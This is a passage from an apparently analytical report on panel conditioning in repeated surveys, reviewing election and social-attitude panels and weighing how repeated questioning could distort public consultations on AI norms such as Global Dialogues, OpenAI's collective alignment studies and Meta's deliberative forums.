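Pew also compared six cohorts, recruited between 2014 and 2020, at up to five points in time. In August 2020, 60% of the newest cohort said they followed government most of the time, compared with 51% to 55% of the older ones. But among the older cohorts, the figure was slightly higher for those who had joined earlier, whereas it would have been lower if each additional year on the panel had reduced it.

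Across the three questions about attention and discussion, 18 of 102 comparisons between cohorts were statistically significant. Chance would produce about five if the comparisons were independent, but they are not, because each cohort appears in many of them. The significant differences did not all run in the same direction. Pew suspects that the cohorts differed in ways that its weights failed to correct. None of the 20 comparisons of party identification was significant.

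Voter registration was the only behaviour Pew thought the panel had changed. At each point in time, the newest cohort had the lowest registration rate. In October 2018, the rate was 76% among that year's recruits, 79% among those who joined in 2015 and 2017, and 82% among those who joined in 2014. Pew's explanation is that joining reminds some people to register.

Attrition could produce the same pattern if people who aren't registered are more likely to leave. Pew used weights to correct for this, but reports that they do not fully remove the panel's surplus of registered voters. The Census Bureau put registration among adult citizens at 67% in 2018, well below the figure for any cohort. The rise in registration is therefore less certain than the experimental result on following public affairs, even though Pew is more confident that the rise reflects a change in behaviour.

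To study turnout, Pew used voting records from before and after people joined, and weighted the cohorts to be as similar as possible in the 2012 election. In 2014, 68% of the only cohort already in the panel voted, compared with 62% to 64% of people who would join later. This looks like mobilisation, but in 2016 and 2018 existing members voted at about the same rate as future recruits.

### Undecided voters in Germany

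None of these studies examined people who were still undecided, as many participants facing an AI norm item probably are. Bergmann and Barth examined undecided voters when they tested their theory, using a panel of German voters interviewed six times before the 2009 federal election. They counted people as undecided if they said they didn't know which party they would vote for, and compared the panel with separate cross-sections.

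Undecided voters usually settle on a party as an election approaches, so a fall in indecision among panel members doesn't by itself show panel conditioning. Bergmann and Barth used the change in the cross-sections as a control. They also weighted the two groups to match in social characteristics and political interest, because interested people are more likely to stay in a panel. Indecision still fell significantly more among panel members than in the general population.

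As the theory predicts, the fall was smaller among people who were quick to name a party at the start or already had extreme views of the parties. A third measure of attitude strength, how consistently people judged the personalities of the two candidates for chancellor, made no difference.

Repeated interviews seem to have led people to decide sooner, or at least to report a decision sooner. The test does not show whether the interviews changed which party people chose. A consultation on AI has no election day by which everyone has to decide, so a gap between panel members and the public could last much longer.

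### Twenty-three rounds in Austria

The Austrian election panel repeated its core questions over seven years. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* reports a test for conditioning in the round after the 2024 parliamentary election, when participants had completed between one and 23 rounds. The test examined whether the number of rounds completed was related to seven signs of careful or careless answering. Several of these signs came from answers to a set of immigration questions that the panel had used in 18 rounds.

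Of the seven measures of response quality, only failure on attention checks was related to experience. In these checks, which some questionnaires include, people are told to pick a particular answer to show that they are reading. Each completed round lowered the chance of failing by 0.3 percentage points, or nearly seven points between someone's first round and their twenty-third. Experienced participants were no more likely than others to say "don't know", give identical answers down a whole list, rush or choose extreme positions. They also took about as long over the questionnaire and rated their own diligence about the same.

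The result for extreme positions counts against Bergmann and Barth's prediction that repeated questions make attitudes more extreme. But the analysis assumes every round has the same effect. If most of the change happens between the first and second rounds, as Bergmann and Barth's theory also predicts, a single slope across 23 rounds could easily miss it. The researchers also did not test whether experienced participants had become more or less favourable to immigration, which is the kind of change an organisation tracking AI norms would need to know about.

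Even the higher pass rate on the attention check after 20 rounds may be due to careless people leaving the panel sooner, rather than to learning by those who stayed. The researchers controlled for characteristics such as age, education and political interest, but these don't measure how carefully somebody reads.

### Why a fresh sample matters

The Austrian researchers had no independent cross-section to compare with their panel. They added new participants over the years, but recruited them from a commercial pool of 154,000 people, where other surveys may already have conditioned them.

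Comparing panel members' answers with their own earlier ones gives weaker evidence still. Pineau, Bilgen and colleagues (2022), in *Panel Effects Exists?*, gave 4,916 members of NORC's AmeriSpeak panel the same questionnaire in 2021 and 2022. Of 37 figures for refusals, "don't know" answers and skipped questions, only four changed significantly, none by as much as one point. On five of seven questions about knowledge and interest, answers were somewhat more accurate or showed more interest the second time. The researchers concluded there was little evidence of conditioning.

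Such a comparison can't separate conditioning from period change. The improvement on the knowledge questions might have come from the first questionnaire or from another year of news. The two effects can also cancel out. If the public became four points more lenient about an AI norm item while earlier questioning made panel members four points stricter, the panel's figure would not change, and the organisation would wrongly conclude that neither had happened. A fresh sample in the second year would show the four-point shift towards leniency.

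These respondents were also panel members before the first questionnaire, so the comparison would miss any change their earliest surveys had caused, as in Lazarsfeld's 1940 study. In 2021, Pineau and colleagues compared newer and longer-standing members and largely found no effects, but that comparison also lacked people who had never taken a survey for the panel.

### Behaviour, engagement and opinion

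The election studies support a small effect on behaviour under some conditions. The careful studies that found an effect used long interviews about politics, and the effect was strongest among people who would not otherwise have voted. Some large experiments found no effect. Voting is also a single act that most people think they ought to perform, whereas participants answering an AI norm item make a judgement about a machine, often with no related action they could take.

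Reports of political engagement seem more sensitive to conditioning. Bartels singled out campaign interest, and experienced members of both Clinton's and Pew's panels tended to report following public affairs less, although the researchers had reason to expect the opposite. A consultation on AI that measures how closely people follow the subject should therefore use their first-round answers. If it used later answers to weight the sample, conditioning could distort the weights as well as the trend.

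AmeriSpeak provides weaker evidence about knowledge, because its gains were not compared with a fresh sample. However, NORC's summary of research on online panels lists knowledge questions among the types for which several studies found modest conditioning.

Repeated interviews barely changed the direction of people's opinions in these studies, but the studies mainly measured party identification and views of presidential candidates. Party identification often lasts for decades, and most Americans had heard a great deal about Bush and Gore by the spring of 2000. The German study, which looked at people without a settled view, did find that repeated interviews had an effect. Many participants in an AI consultation will be closer to undecided voters than to committed partisans, so the stability of opinions about Bush and Gore is weak evidence that participants' answers will be just as stable.

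## What panels on social attitudes have found

Surveys of social attitudes ask about immigration, welfare, pensions and other matters on which many people have never taken a position, so they are a closer guide to questions about AI norms than surveys about presidential candidates. Researchers have looked for two kinds of effect from taking part in earlier rounds. Taking part may change the average answer. It may also make people's answers more or less consistent, from round to round or across related questions, even if the average stays the same.

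### Knowledge and attitudes

Toepoel, Das and van Soest (2009), in *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning*, put the same nine yes-or-no questions about food infections and pensions to two online panels that a Dutch research institute was running in June 2007. The 981 experienced respondents had belonged to their panel for an average of six years and eight months and received a questionnaire every week. The 2,809 new respondents were answering their panel's first questionnaire.

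| Question | Type | "Yes", experienced | "Yes", fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what campylobacter is | Knowledge | 25.2% | 13.9% |
| Knows what salmonella is | Knowledge | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Knows what cross-infection is | Knowledge | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Has heard of a foundation that promotes pension awareness | Knowledge | 39.7% | 22.0% |
| Thought about retirement age in the past year | Behaviour | 60.5% | 59.1% |
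| Expects higher pensions in ten years | Attitude | 24.1% | 26.8% |
| Expects people to be more satisfied with their pensions in ten years | Attitude | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| Expects many people to retire partially | Attitude | 64.0% | 62.8% |
| Is retired | Fact | 21.8% | 20.9% |

Only three differences were statistically significant, and all concerned knowledge. The gap was widest for the less familiar subjects, campylobacter (a bacterium that causes diarrhoea) and the pension foundation. Almost everyone already knew about salmonella, so people had little left to learn from repeated questions. Nobody tested whether people who said "yes" knew the answer.

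The more often people had answered exactly the same knowledge question, the more likely they were to say "yes". Once Toepoel and colleagues took this into account, neither the panel someone belonged to nor how long they had been a member made a significant difference. General experience of surveys therefore did not explain the gaps.

This makes the result for attitudes less reassuring than it looks. The experienced panel had answered earlier questions about pensions, but never these three attitude items in the same words, so the comparison lacked the exact repetition that seems to have produced the effect on knowledge. The three items are also about what people expect to happen to pensions, whereas an AI norm item is about what ought to happen. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about three points, so the comparison could have missed a small effect.

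An average can also stay the same when conditioning affects groups in opposite ways. In both panels, better-educated people were more likely than others to have thought about their retirement age, but the difference was much larger in the experienced panel. Toepoel and colleagues suggest that interviews about pensions prompted the better educated to think about retirement and had the opposite effect on the less educated.

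Other research has mostly found the same contrast between knowledge and attitudes. *Can I Use a Panel?* (Das, Toepoel and van Soest, 2007) found conditioning in knowledge questions but not in questions about attitudes or behaviour. Binswanger and colleagues chose difficult questions about attitudes and preferences, and concluded that conditioning was not a serious problem even for these. An exception is Wang, Cantor and Safir (2000), which Toepoel and colleagues cite. It found effects on four of 32 questions, where one or two would be expected by chance. One of the four was about people's confidence in getting medical care.

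An organisation consulting on AI should therefore not use returning participants to measure public awareness. If it asks them every year whether they have heard of software that infers emotions from a face, some will learn about the software from the question.

### A small shift that adds up

A question about life satisfaction provides better evidence that taking part in earlier rounds can change the average answer. The UK Household Longitudinal Study randomly divided its main sample into 24 monthly groups. It first approached these groups between January 2009 and December 2010, and tried to return to each one every 12 months. In 2010, half of the sample was therefore answering for the second time while the other half was answering for the first, and the two halves remained one round apart in later years.

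Van Landeghem (2019), in *Stable Traits but Unstable Measures?*, compared the halves within each calendar year, so news and economic conditions could not explain a difference between them. The analysis covered about 12,000 people who had completed all five rounds and were no older than 58 in 2010. People in both halves had stayed for the same number of rounds, so attrition should have affected them similarly.

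Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. In all four years, the more experienced half gave lower ratings on average, and three of the four differences were statistically significant. People answering for the second time were 3.4% of a standard deviation below those answering for the first. The gap was 4.4% between the fourth time and the third, and 3.1% between the fifth and the fourth. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.)

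Each gap is tiny, but it reflects only one additional round. Together they imply that five rounds lower the average by at least 11% of a standard deviation. For a yes-or-no question with 60% support, the standard deviation is 49 percentage points, so if an AI norm item with that support behaved like life satisfaction, conditioning would move its result by roughly two points a round and more than five points by the fifth. An effect of this size would be hard to spot between two rounds but large enough to mislead over five, though nobody has shown that AI norm items behave this way.

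The two halves may have differed from the start, so Van Landeghem also compared the half of the panel that began in 2009 with 10,537 British answers from the Eurobarometer, which questions new people each time. Between 2009 and 2010, life satisfaction in the panel fell by 6.2% of a standard deviation relative to the Eurobarometer. This supports conditioning as the explanation, although the two surveys differ in other ways.

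Van Landeghem also showed how the effect creates false trends. Satisfaction with life, health, income and leisure changed little or not at all when people in one year were compared with people of the same panel tenure in the next. When the analysis ignored tenure, all four measures appeared to change significantly from year to year.

### Questions close to the topic

Cornesse and colleagues also found differences in averages in an experiment that gave most of a German panel 16 extra weekly surveys about COVID-19. They compared answers to 86 questions, some in more than one round, for a total of 112 tests. Five differences remained after a strict correction for the number of tests.

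Four of these differences were on questions that mentioned the pandemic. People who had taken the extra surveys felt less personally threatened by the virus, by 0.81 points on an 11-point scale, and thought they were less likely to catch it. Yet they were more concerned about COVID-19 in general, by 0.22 points on a four-point scale. They were also more in favour of giving Germany's federal states more power to make decisions in a pandemic, by 0.47 points on an 11-point scale. The fifth was that they reported feeling less depressed.

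The question about the federal states resembles an AI norm item more closely than anything in the Dutch study. It concerns what an institution should be allowed to do in a situation that few people had considered before 2020. The difference appeared in September 2021, more than a year after the extra surveys had ended. This was one item among many, and panel members answered it only once in the period, so the result doesn't establish a general rule, but it does show that a year's gap may not be enough for conditioning to fade.

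The comparison was also not fully randomized, because in their main analysis Cornesse and colleagues counted people as having received the extra surveys only if they had answered at least one. People who chose to answer may have been more interested in the pandemic, but they did not differ significantly from the control group in age, education or other background characteristics.

The US General Social Survey provides evidence from a wider range of questions, on subjects including abortion, crime, government spending, civil liberties, religion and women's rights. In research that led to a 2017 article with Warren and Florencia Torche, Halpern-Manners compared people who joined the survey in 2006 with people who joined in 2008, choosing the groups so that attrition could not explain the differences. The results suggested that conditioning could affect a wide variety of attitudes and behaviours,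 including many that sociologists commonly study. Conditioning could affect this many subjects and still leave most answers unchanged.

Halpern-Manners expected panel conditioning particularly where an honest answer might conflict with social norms, as with questions about racial attitudes, drug use or infidelity. A first interview can make people notice that they differ from their peers. Some may then change their attitude or behaviour, while others may change only what they report. The same could happen with a question about AI norms if a participant realised halfway through the questionnaire that their view of a partner's privacy would shock most people.

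The General Social Survey leaves two years between rounds. In a separate online experiment, Halpern-Manners found that conditioning was stronger when surveys were one month apart than when they were one year apart. Effects were also stronger for past events that people find hard to recall on the spot. Cornesse and colleagues cite another experiment, by Torche and others (2012), which still found effects on reports of drug use after a year. Longer gaps probably help, but these studies don't establish an interval after which an organisation could ignore conditioning.

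### Do attitudes become firmer?

The cognitive stimulus hypothesis can be right even if averages never move, because it also predicts steadier and more consistent answers.

Some of the earliest evidence comes from the British Social Attitudes panel. Toepoel and colleagues report that Waterton and Lievesley (1989) found that taking part in earlier rounds made people more "politicized", more honest and less likely to answer "don't know". Cornesse and colleagues call the evidence for politicisation circumstantial, because the study was not an experiment. Attrition could also explain the apparent politicisation if people with little interest in politics were the first to leave.

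*Panel conditioning and scale reliability* reports that in the British Household Panel Study, answers to a set of political attitude questions became more consistent with one another between the first and second time people answered them, but not after that. Most of the increase came from people least engaged with politics.

Both details fit the hypothesis. The first interview prompted people to think about politics, and those who had thought about it least had the most to gain. Attrition is a less likely explanation, because people continue to leave a panel after the second round, when consistency had stopped increasing. But familiarity with the questionnaire could have had much the same effect. If disengaged people were more likely to misread a question or an answer scale the first time, their answers would be more consistent the second time even if they had not thought about politics in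 between.

Sturgis and colleagues also used this panel to test their hypothesis. According to Toepoel and colleagues' summary of the analysis, repeated interviews made attitude measures more reliable and stable, and increased people's interest in social and political issues. A researcher who ignored these effects would overestimate how sophisticated and engaged the public is.

More consistent answers can distort a consultation's findings about groups even when the overall average is right. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with other variables. If the other variable is measured perfectly, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error). Suppose the true correlation between age and strictness about privacy is 0.5. If conditioning raises the reliability of a privacy scale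 from 0.5 to 0.7, the observed correlation rises from 0.35 to 0.42. The organisation might then report a growing divide between young and old even though neither group's views had changed.

### Four rounds in Australia

Pennay and colleagues looked for the predicted changes among 1,333 members of the Life in Australia panel who had answered a survey on social cohesion every July from 2018 to 2021. To measure validity, they took five pairs of questions, each pair on a different aspect of social cohesion, and calculated how much of the variation in answers a single underlying attitude could explain.

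Validity rose significantly for two pairs, one about economic opportunity and support for people on low incomes, the other about acceptance of immigrants and ethnic minorities. It fell for a pair about satisfaction with finances and general happiness. It did not change significantly for the pairs on belonging and political participation.

People's answers did not become clearly more or less stable from year to year either. For each of 28 questions, Pennay and colleagues compared the correlation between the 2018 and 2019 answers with the correlations between later pairs of years. The correlation tended to rise for 15 questions and fall for 13. Only two of the rises and three of the falls were statistically significant.

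Even if answers had become steadier, that would not necessarily have shown deeper thought. On average, people gave the same answer in all four years to 10.7 of the 28 questions. On the 24 questions with five-point scales, they most often repeated the second option, usually "agree". Pennay and colleagues suspect that some were agreeing out of habit to save effort. That is possible, but a moderate "agree" is also a common sincere opinion, and people who hold it have good reason to repeat it.

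These results are evidence against a steady, general firming of attitudes. They are weaker evidence against the pattern in the British Household Panel, where the change stopped after the second round. Pennay and colleagues fitted a straight line through the rounds, which would make a single early jump harder to detect. Their sample also excluded everyone who had missed a round, so its members were unusually loyal to the panel.

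Pennay and colleagues suggest another reason why the older studies found more conditioning. Participants in a traditional longitudinal survey know that the interviewer will come back to the same topic, whereas members of an online panel usually don't. People who expect the questions again may think about them more in the meantime. An organisation that announces an annual consultation on AI might therefore create more conditioning than one that sends each questionnaire without announcing it in advance.

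Kraemer and colleagues, in *Panel Conditioning in a Probability-Based Longitudinal Study*, compared three groups with different levels of experience in the German GESIS Panel and found that experience improved some aspects of response quality and worsened others. Pennay and colleagues reported that more experienced members were no less likely to answer "don't know", contrary to the hypothesis and to the Dutch findings on difficult questions. Researchers have not settled the matter, and *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) again raises the possibility that they could mistake reflection prompted by interviews for real social change.

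The evidence for the cognitive stimulus hypothesis is strongest for people who have thought little about a topic and are answering questions on it for the second time. Many participants in an AI consultation will be in that position.

### More respectable answers

The small increase in socially desirable answers in the Australian study came from 13 questions on which people might want to appear tolerant or fair, eight of them about immigration. The average score rose from 3.28 to 3.39, on a scale from 1 to about 4.8. Over the four rounds, 42.5% of people moved towards socially desirable answers on balance, 22.5% moved away from them and the rest showed no net change. The typical shift was a net gain of about half a question out of 13.

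Panel conditioning may not have caused the rise. The average barely moved in the first three rounds, and most of the increase came between July 2020 and July 2021. If people were becoming more attached to the panel, as Pennay and colleagues suggest, the rise would probably have been more gradual. A real change in Australian attitudes during the pandemic would produce the same figures, and the study had no fresh participants for comparison to rule that out.

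Conservative voters and people who had not finished school moved towards socially desirable answers on more questions than most. But they also gave fewer such answers at first, so they had more room to move. Some of their first answers will also have been unusually low by chance, and would have risen the next time anyway. Organisations should therefore be wary of concluding that these groups are especially susceptible to conditioning.

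The GESIS Panel did have less experienced members for comparison. Pennay and colleagues report that members seeing a set of 23 sensitive questions for the second time skipped more of them than members seeing them for the first time. This suggests that experience made people less frank, whereas the British Social Attitudes results suggested the opposite. But skipping a question is an indirect sign that someone wants to look good, and it may also reflect boredom.

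### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from testing many questions at once. Before correcting for the number of tests, Cornesse and colleagues found significant differences in 21 of 112. They conclude that most were probably flukes, and suspect that similar flukes explain some of the inconsistent results in other studies. Researchers may also find it easier to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't.

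Their conclusion seems too strong. If the extra surveys had changed nothing, about six tests should have been significant by chance, but 21 were. The tests are not fully independent, so this comparison is rough. But the differences were also most common where conditioning should be greatest. They appeared in 8 of 22 tests on questions that mentioned COVID-19, 6 of 29 on other questions taken from the extra surveys, and 7 of 61 on unrelated questions. The strict correction guards against reporting even one false effect, so it misses small real ones. The extra surveys probably affected more than five questions, though well below 21.

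Other findings conflict because everyone who stays in an ordinary panel completes one more round each year, so researchers have to make assumptions to separate the effects of experience from those of time. Life satisfaction fell in the early rounds of a large German panel, and Van Landeghem's earlier work found that experienced members of German and Swiss panels were less satisfied than newcomers. Wooden and Li could not confirm the effect in an Australian panel, where they found large changes over time in opposite directions for men and women.

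In Van Landeghem's simulated data, such analyses produced badly wrong estimates when people who missed rounds were unusually satisfied, even though this affected only 6.2% of the observations in later rounds. The UK study avoids this problem because, with its random monthly groups, people in the same year have been in the panel for different lengths of time.

Studies also differ in what they count as experience. The experienced Dutch respondents had years of practice but had not seen the exact attitude items before. In the German experiment, the control group was experienced too. A study can therefore find little effect because its comparison group is nearly as experienced, or because its respondents have not answered the same questions before.

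### Which AI norm items are most at risk

Averages are most likely to shift on items that depend on something participants did not know before the consultation. Answers to the Dutch knowledge questions shifted by up to 18 points, far more than answers to any attitude question in these studies. Whether an AI system should be allowed to infer emotions from a face is a question about norms, but someone who learned in the first round that this was possible may answer differently the next time. This is an inference, because the existing studies have not tested items that combine norms and knowledge in this way.

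Answers about unfamiliar policies or powers that the consultation covers intensively, such as whether an AI system may report a user to the police, are the next most likely to change. The German question about the powers of federal states is the closest precedent. Answers to broad questions on which people already have a view, such as whether AI should respect privacy, are less likely to change much on average. Small shifts in each round could still add up over several years for any of these items.

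Reliability depends more on who is answering than on the subject. Participants who took little interest in AI before the first round are the most likely to give more consistent answers in the second. The first round may have changed them even if their average answer stays the same, and the organisation should be cautious about any new correlation or division between groups that appears in the second round.

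## Who is consulted repeatedly about AI, and what could shift

Of the organisations that consult the public about AI, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, probably comes closest to tracking AI norms over time. Every other month, about 1,000 people from around the world join its online discussions, called Global Dialogues. According to its *Global Dialogues* page, the organisers planned from the start to repeat some questions in every round and to use the results to inform decisions about AI development.

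The rounds include questions about AI norms. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, 28% of participants thought an AI system should go against existing rules or authorities when its own calculations point to a better result. In its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, and 73% supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to AI. If one of these figures rises in a later round, readers will probably take it as a change in world opinion. Panel conditioning could be responsible only if the same people can take part more than once.

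### Who answers Global Dialogues

The participants come from Prolific, a company that maintains a pool of paid research participants. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), Prolific's own account of the work, describes how the company fills each round. It groups countries into regions and gives each region places in proportion to its population. In regions where it has many members, it balances participants by sex and country, but where it has few, anyone in the region can take a place on a first-come, first-served basis. If places remain empty, the company sends people direct messages.

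Banks mentions no rule that excludes people who took part in an earlier round, so Global Dialogues may include returning participants even though it is a repeated cross-section in form. The organisers call their repeated questions "longitudinal", but that word can refer to repeated questions or to repeated interviews with the same people. They announced that they would "introduce longitudinal panels" in 2026, which suggests that the earlier rounds were not meant to be a panel.

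The published totals don't show how many people took part more than once either. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists between 971 and 1,280 participants in each of the first seven rounds, or 7,522 altogether. The index for 2025 gives "more than 6,000 people" over seven rounds. The difference of about 1,500 could be repeat appearances, or "more than 6,000" may just be a cautious description of 7,522. The review of 2025 gives a third figure, over 10,000 participants in six rounds.

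Returning participants are most likely where Prolific has few members. Suppose a region has 200 active members and 60 places in each round. Even if the company chose people at random every time, 88% of those in the seventh round would have taken part before. In a region with 20,000 members, the figure would be under 2%. Any conditioning would build up in the first region and barely affect the second, and the organisers might report that opinion in the two regions was diverging.

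Changes in who takes part could also create a false trend, even if nobody took part twice. Hadfield and Konya scored each round on how closely its participants matched the world's population. By continent, the third round scored 0.89 and the fifth 0.77, meaning that 11% of the third round's participants and 23% of the fifth's would have had to come from a different continent to match the world. Weighting can correct for this, but it makes the estimates less precise and can't represent groups from which nobody took part.

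### Other consultations

AI companies have also consulted the public about how their systems should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes an exercise for OpenAI in June 2023, in which 1,000 Americans ranked statements about how to make AI safe and added their own. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to prompts on which people's values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, and adopted some changes as a result. It acknowledged that its methods did not yet capture how principles shift over time. Many of the same participants then took part in a follow-up study.

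*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an Anthropic exercise in which researchers collected public preferences through Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements. The researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language, and trained a language model to follow it.

Meta has held large forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, participants considered what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. The forum a year later was about AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Because the topic changed, any difference between the two forums' results would be hard to read as a trend.

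Opinion polls provide longer series. Pew asks about AI on the standing panel described earlier. The polling company Ipsos has run an annual survey of attitudes to AI since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the participating countries have changed, so a comparison between two years should include only countries that took part in both.

| Consultation | Design | Rounds | Who answers after the first round |
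|---|---|---|---|
| Pew's American Trends Panel | Panel | About two surveys a month, some of them on AI | Existing members and new recruits |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study and its follow-up | Panel with fresh participants added | Two | 685 returning and 297 fresh participants |
| Meta and Stanford forum, 2023 | Panel over a short period | Two, before and after deliberation | The same people, including a control group |
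| Global Dialogues | Repeated cross-section in form | Seven by early 2026 | A new selection from Prolific's pool, with no stated rule against returning |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | Repeated cross-section | Annual since 2022 | People in a changing set of countries |
| Risk exercise for OpenAI, 2023 | One-off | One, lasting two weeks | Nobody |
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | One-off | One | Nobody |

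A one-off exercise has no earlier rounds that could condition its participants, but an organisation could introduce conditioning later by consulting the same people again. Returning to them would be tempting because they have already agreed to take part once and their first answers would provide a baseline.

### Asking the same moral question again

Two studies repeatedly gave the same people the same moral choices to test whether their answers were stable enough to guide an AI system. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants faced 60 of these choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices appeared in every session, with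 the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats.

The larger of two experiments analysed answers from 52 people, who saw each of the six repeated choices twice per session. On three easy choices, they almost always picked the same patient. On three controversial ones, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's own usual choice. In the smaller experiment, which had 19 people and simpler descriptions of the patients, the rate was 5% to 10% on choices the researchers had intended to be controversial.

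These percentages measure instability, not conditioning. An answer is unstable if it depends on the day of the interview, and conditioned if it depends on whether the person has been interviewed before. Someone torn between two patients might choose patient A on Monday and patient B on Tuesday, and would have been just as torn if Tuesday had been their first interview.

People can also change their answers without changing the overall result, because switches in opposite directions cancel out, as they largely did among voters in the 1940 election study. Boerstler and colleagues examined how stable each person's preferences were, but did not test whether the group's overall preferences changed.

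The measure also ignores the order of the answers. A person who chose A in the first ten presentations and B in the last ten would score 50% for stability, as would someone who alternated between A and B throughout. The first pattern might be a sign of conditioning, while the second looks like wavering. To distinguish them, researchers would have to check whether answers tended to shift in one direction over the sessions.

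Wavering seems the better explanation for at least some of the switches. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. People were less consistent when the two patients' scores were close. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1, which suggests they were not simply rushing.

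The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and used it to predict the person's choice between every possible pair of patients. Models from different sessions of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. But even when Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models matched on only about 89% of pairs, so much of the apparent disagreement between a person's sessions came from estimating each model from 60 choices.

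### A change that resembles conditioning

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found a pattern that looks more like conditioning. The researchers asked people to take part in up to five sessions, with no more than three days between them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. When a choice was repeated, those who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice.

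Keswani and colleagues also estimated, for each session, how much each person relied on eight patient features. Among the 196 people whose repeated answers were steadier, choices tended to depend on fewer features in later sessions. For example, someone might have begun by weighing life expectancy, children, alcohol and time on the waiting list, and ended by looking mainly at life expectancy. Their answers to the repeated choices could stay much the same because the patient they favoured was still ahead on the feature that mattered most to them.

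Something similar could happen with AI norm items. A participant might say in every round that an AI system should refuse to help a user read a partner's messages. In the first round she weighs the partner's privacy against the user's possible fear of violence, but by the third she thinks only about privacy. Although her answer to the repeated item stays the same, she might answer a new item about a frightened user differently than she would have in the first round.

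Outside events are unlikely to have made people simplify their choices about kidneys within two weeks, so participation itself may well be responsible. Attrition is another possibility. If people who used simple rules were more likely to keep coming back, the average number of features would fall even though nobody had changed. Analyzing only the people who completed all five sessions would rule out that explanation.

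If participation is responsible, Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have become tired and looked only at the most important features to save effort. Or people may have worked out what they cared about by making many choices, so their later answers would reflect better-formed preferences. The first would be a change in reporting and the second a change in attitude. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the two can't be distinguished from the choices alone, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

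Both kidney studies questioned people far more intensively than most consultations do, so their results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a yearly consultation. Neither compared returning participants with new ones, though this would have been fairly easy to do, for instance by recruiting 100 new people on the last day and giving them the same 60 choices. An organisation recruiting through Prolific can also keep earlier participants out, as Boerstler and colleagues did by excluding anyone who had taken part in one of their previous kidney studies.

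### Returning and fresh participants in an OpenAI study

OpenAI's follow-up did question both returning and new participants in the same study. In the original exercise, participants had ranked four responses to each prompt and rated criteria for a good response, such as presenting both sides of an argument. They could also add their own criteria. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) combined these criteria into a score for judging any response to the same prompt. To test the score, they had 685 returning participants and 297 new ones rank three responses to each of up to 20 prompts. The returning participants saw only prompts they had already rated, while the new ones had seen neither the prompts nor the criteria.

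In both groups, the response people preferred had the higher score a little over 60% of the time. If the first round had made people stick to the criteria they had rated or written, the score should have predicted the returning participants' choices better than the other group's. The study found no sign of a large difference.

This is weak evidence against conditioning, because Hitzig and colleagues set out to test the score, not conditioning. Each score pooled ratings from many people, so one person's attachment to their own criteria would hardly affect it. The fresh participants also came from 31 countries and the original ones from 19, so a difference in nationality could have hidden an effect of the first round.

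Even if the two percentages matched exactly, the groups might have wanted different things. The score could fail on prompts about politics in one group and religion in the other, and still be right 60% of the time in both. A better test would compare how often each group put the same response first, after weighting the groups to match by country. If 55% of returning participants and 45% of new ones preferred the more cautious response, conditioning would be a serious possibility. Attrition could also explain the gap, since nearly a third of the original participants did not take part again.

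### Forums that inform participants

*Navigating the Future of AI*, by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the 2023 Meta forum as a Deliberative Poll with 1,545 participants in several countries. In a Deliberative Poll, people answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, then answer the survey again. A control group that did not deliberate also rated the proposals before and after the deliberation (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024).

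The analysis used "difference in differences", which subtracts the control group's change from the participants' change. If support for a proposal rose from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 53% in the control group, the estimated effect of the forum would be nine percentage points. The subtraction removes the effects of news between the two surveys and of having answered the first survey, because both groups experienced both.

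The comparison therefore measures the forum's effect well, but it can't reveal conditioning. In this example, the three-point rise in the control group could be period change, conditioning or both. To separate the two, the organisers would need a third group who answered only the second survey. If 51% of that group supported the proposal, and the groups were otherwise alike, one point of the rise would be period change and two would be conditioning.

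Those two points would greatly understate the problem if Meta went back to the forum's participants a year later. The participants would return with what they had learned from the briefing, the experts and one another. Whatever remained of the nine-point effect would now count as conditioning, because an earlier round caused it. An organisation that informs people in one round and surveys them in the next should therefore not rely on estimates from panels whose members only answer questions.

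### Which AI norm items are most exposed

None of these studies measures panel conditioning directly, so predictions about particular AI norm items have to be inferred from research on other subjects and from how the consultations work.

The kidney studies suggest that answers are easiest to move when a person finds the choice close, which is different from the public being evenly divided. Abortion divides many countries, but plenty of people on both sides would give the same answer in every round. An item with 70% support could still be easy to move if most of its supporters were only just in favour.

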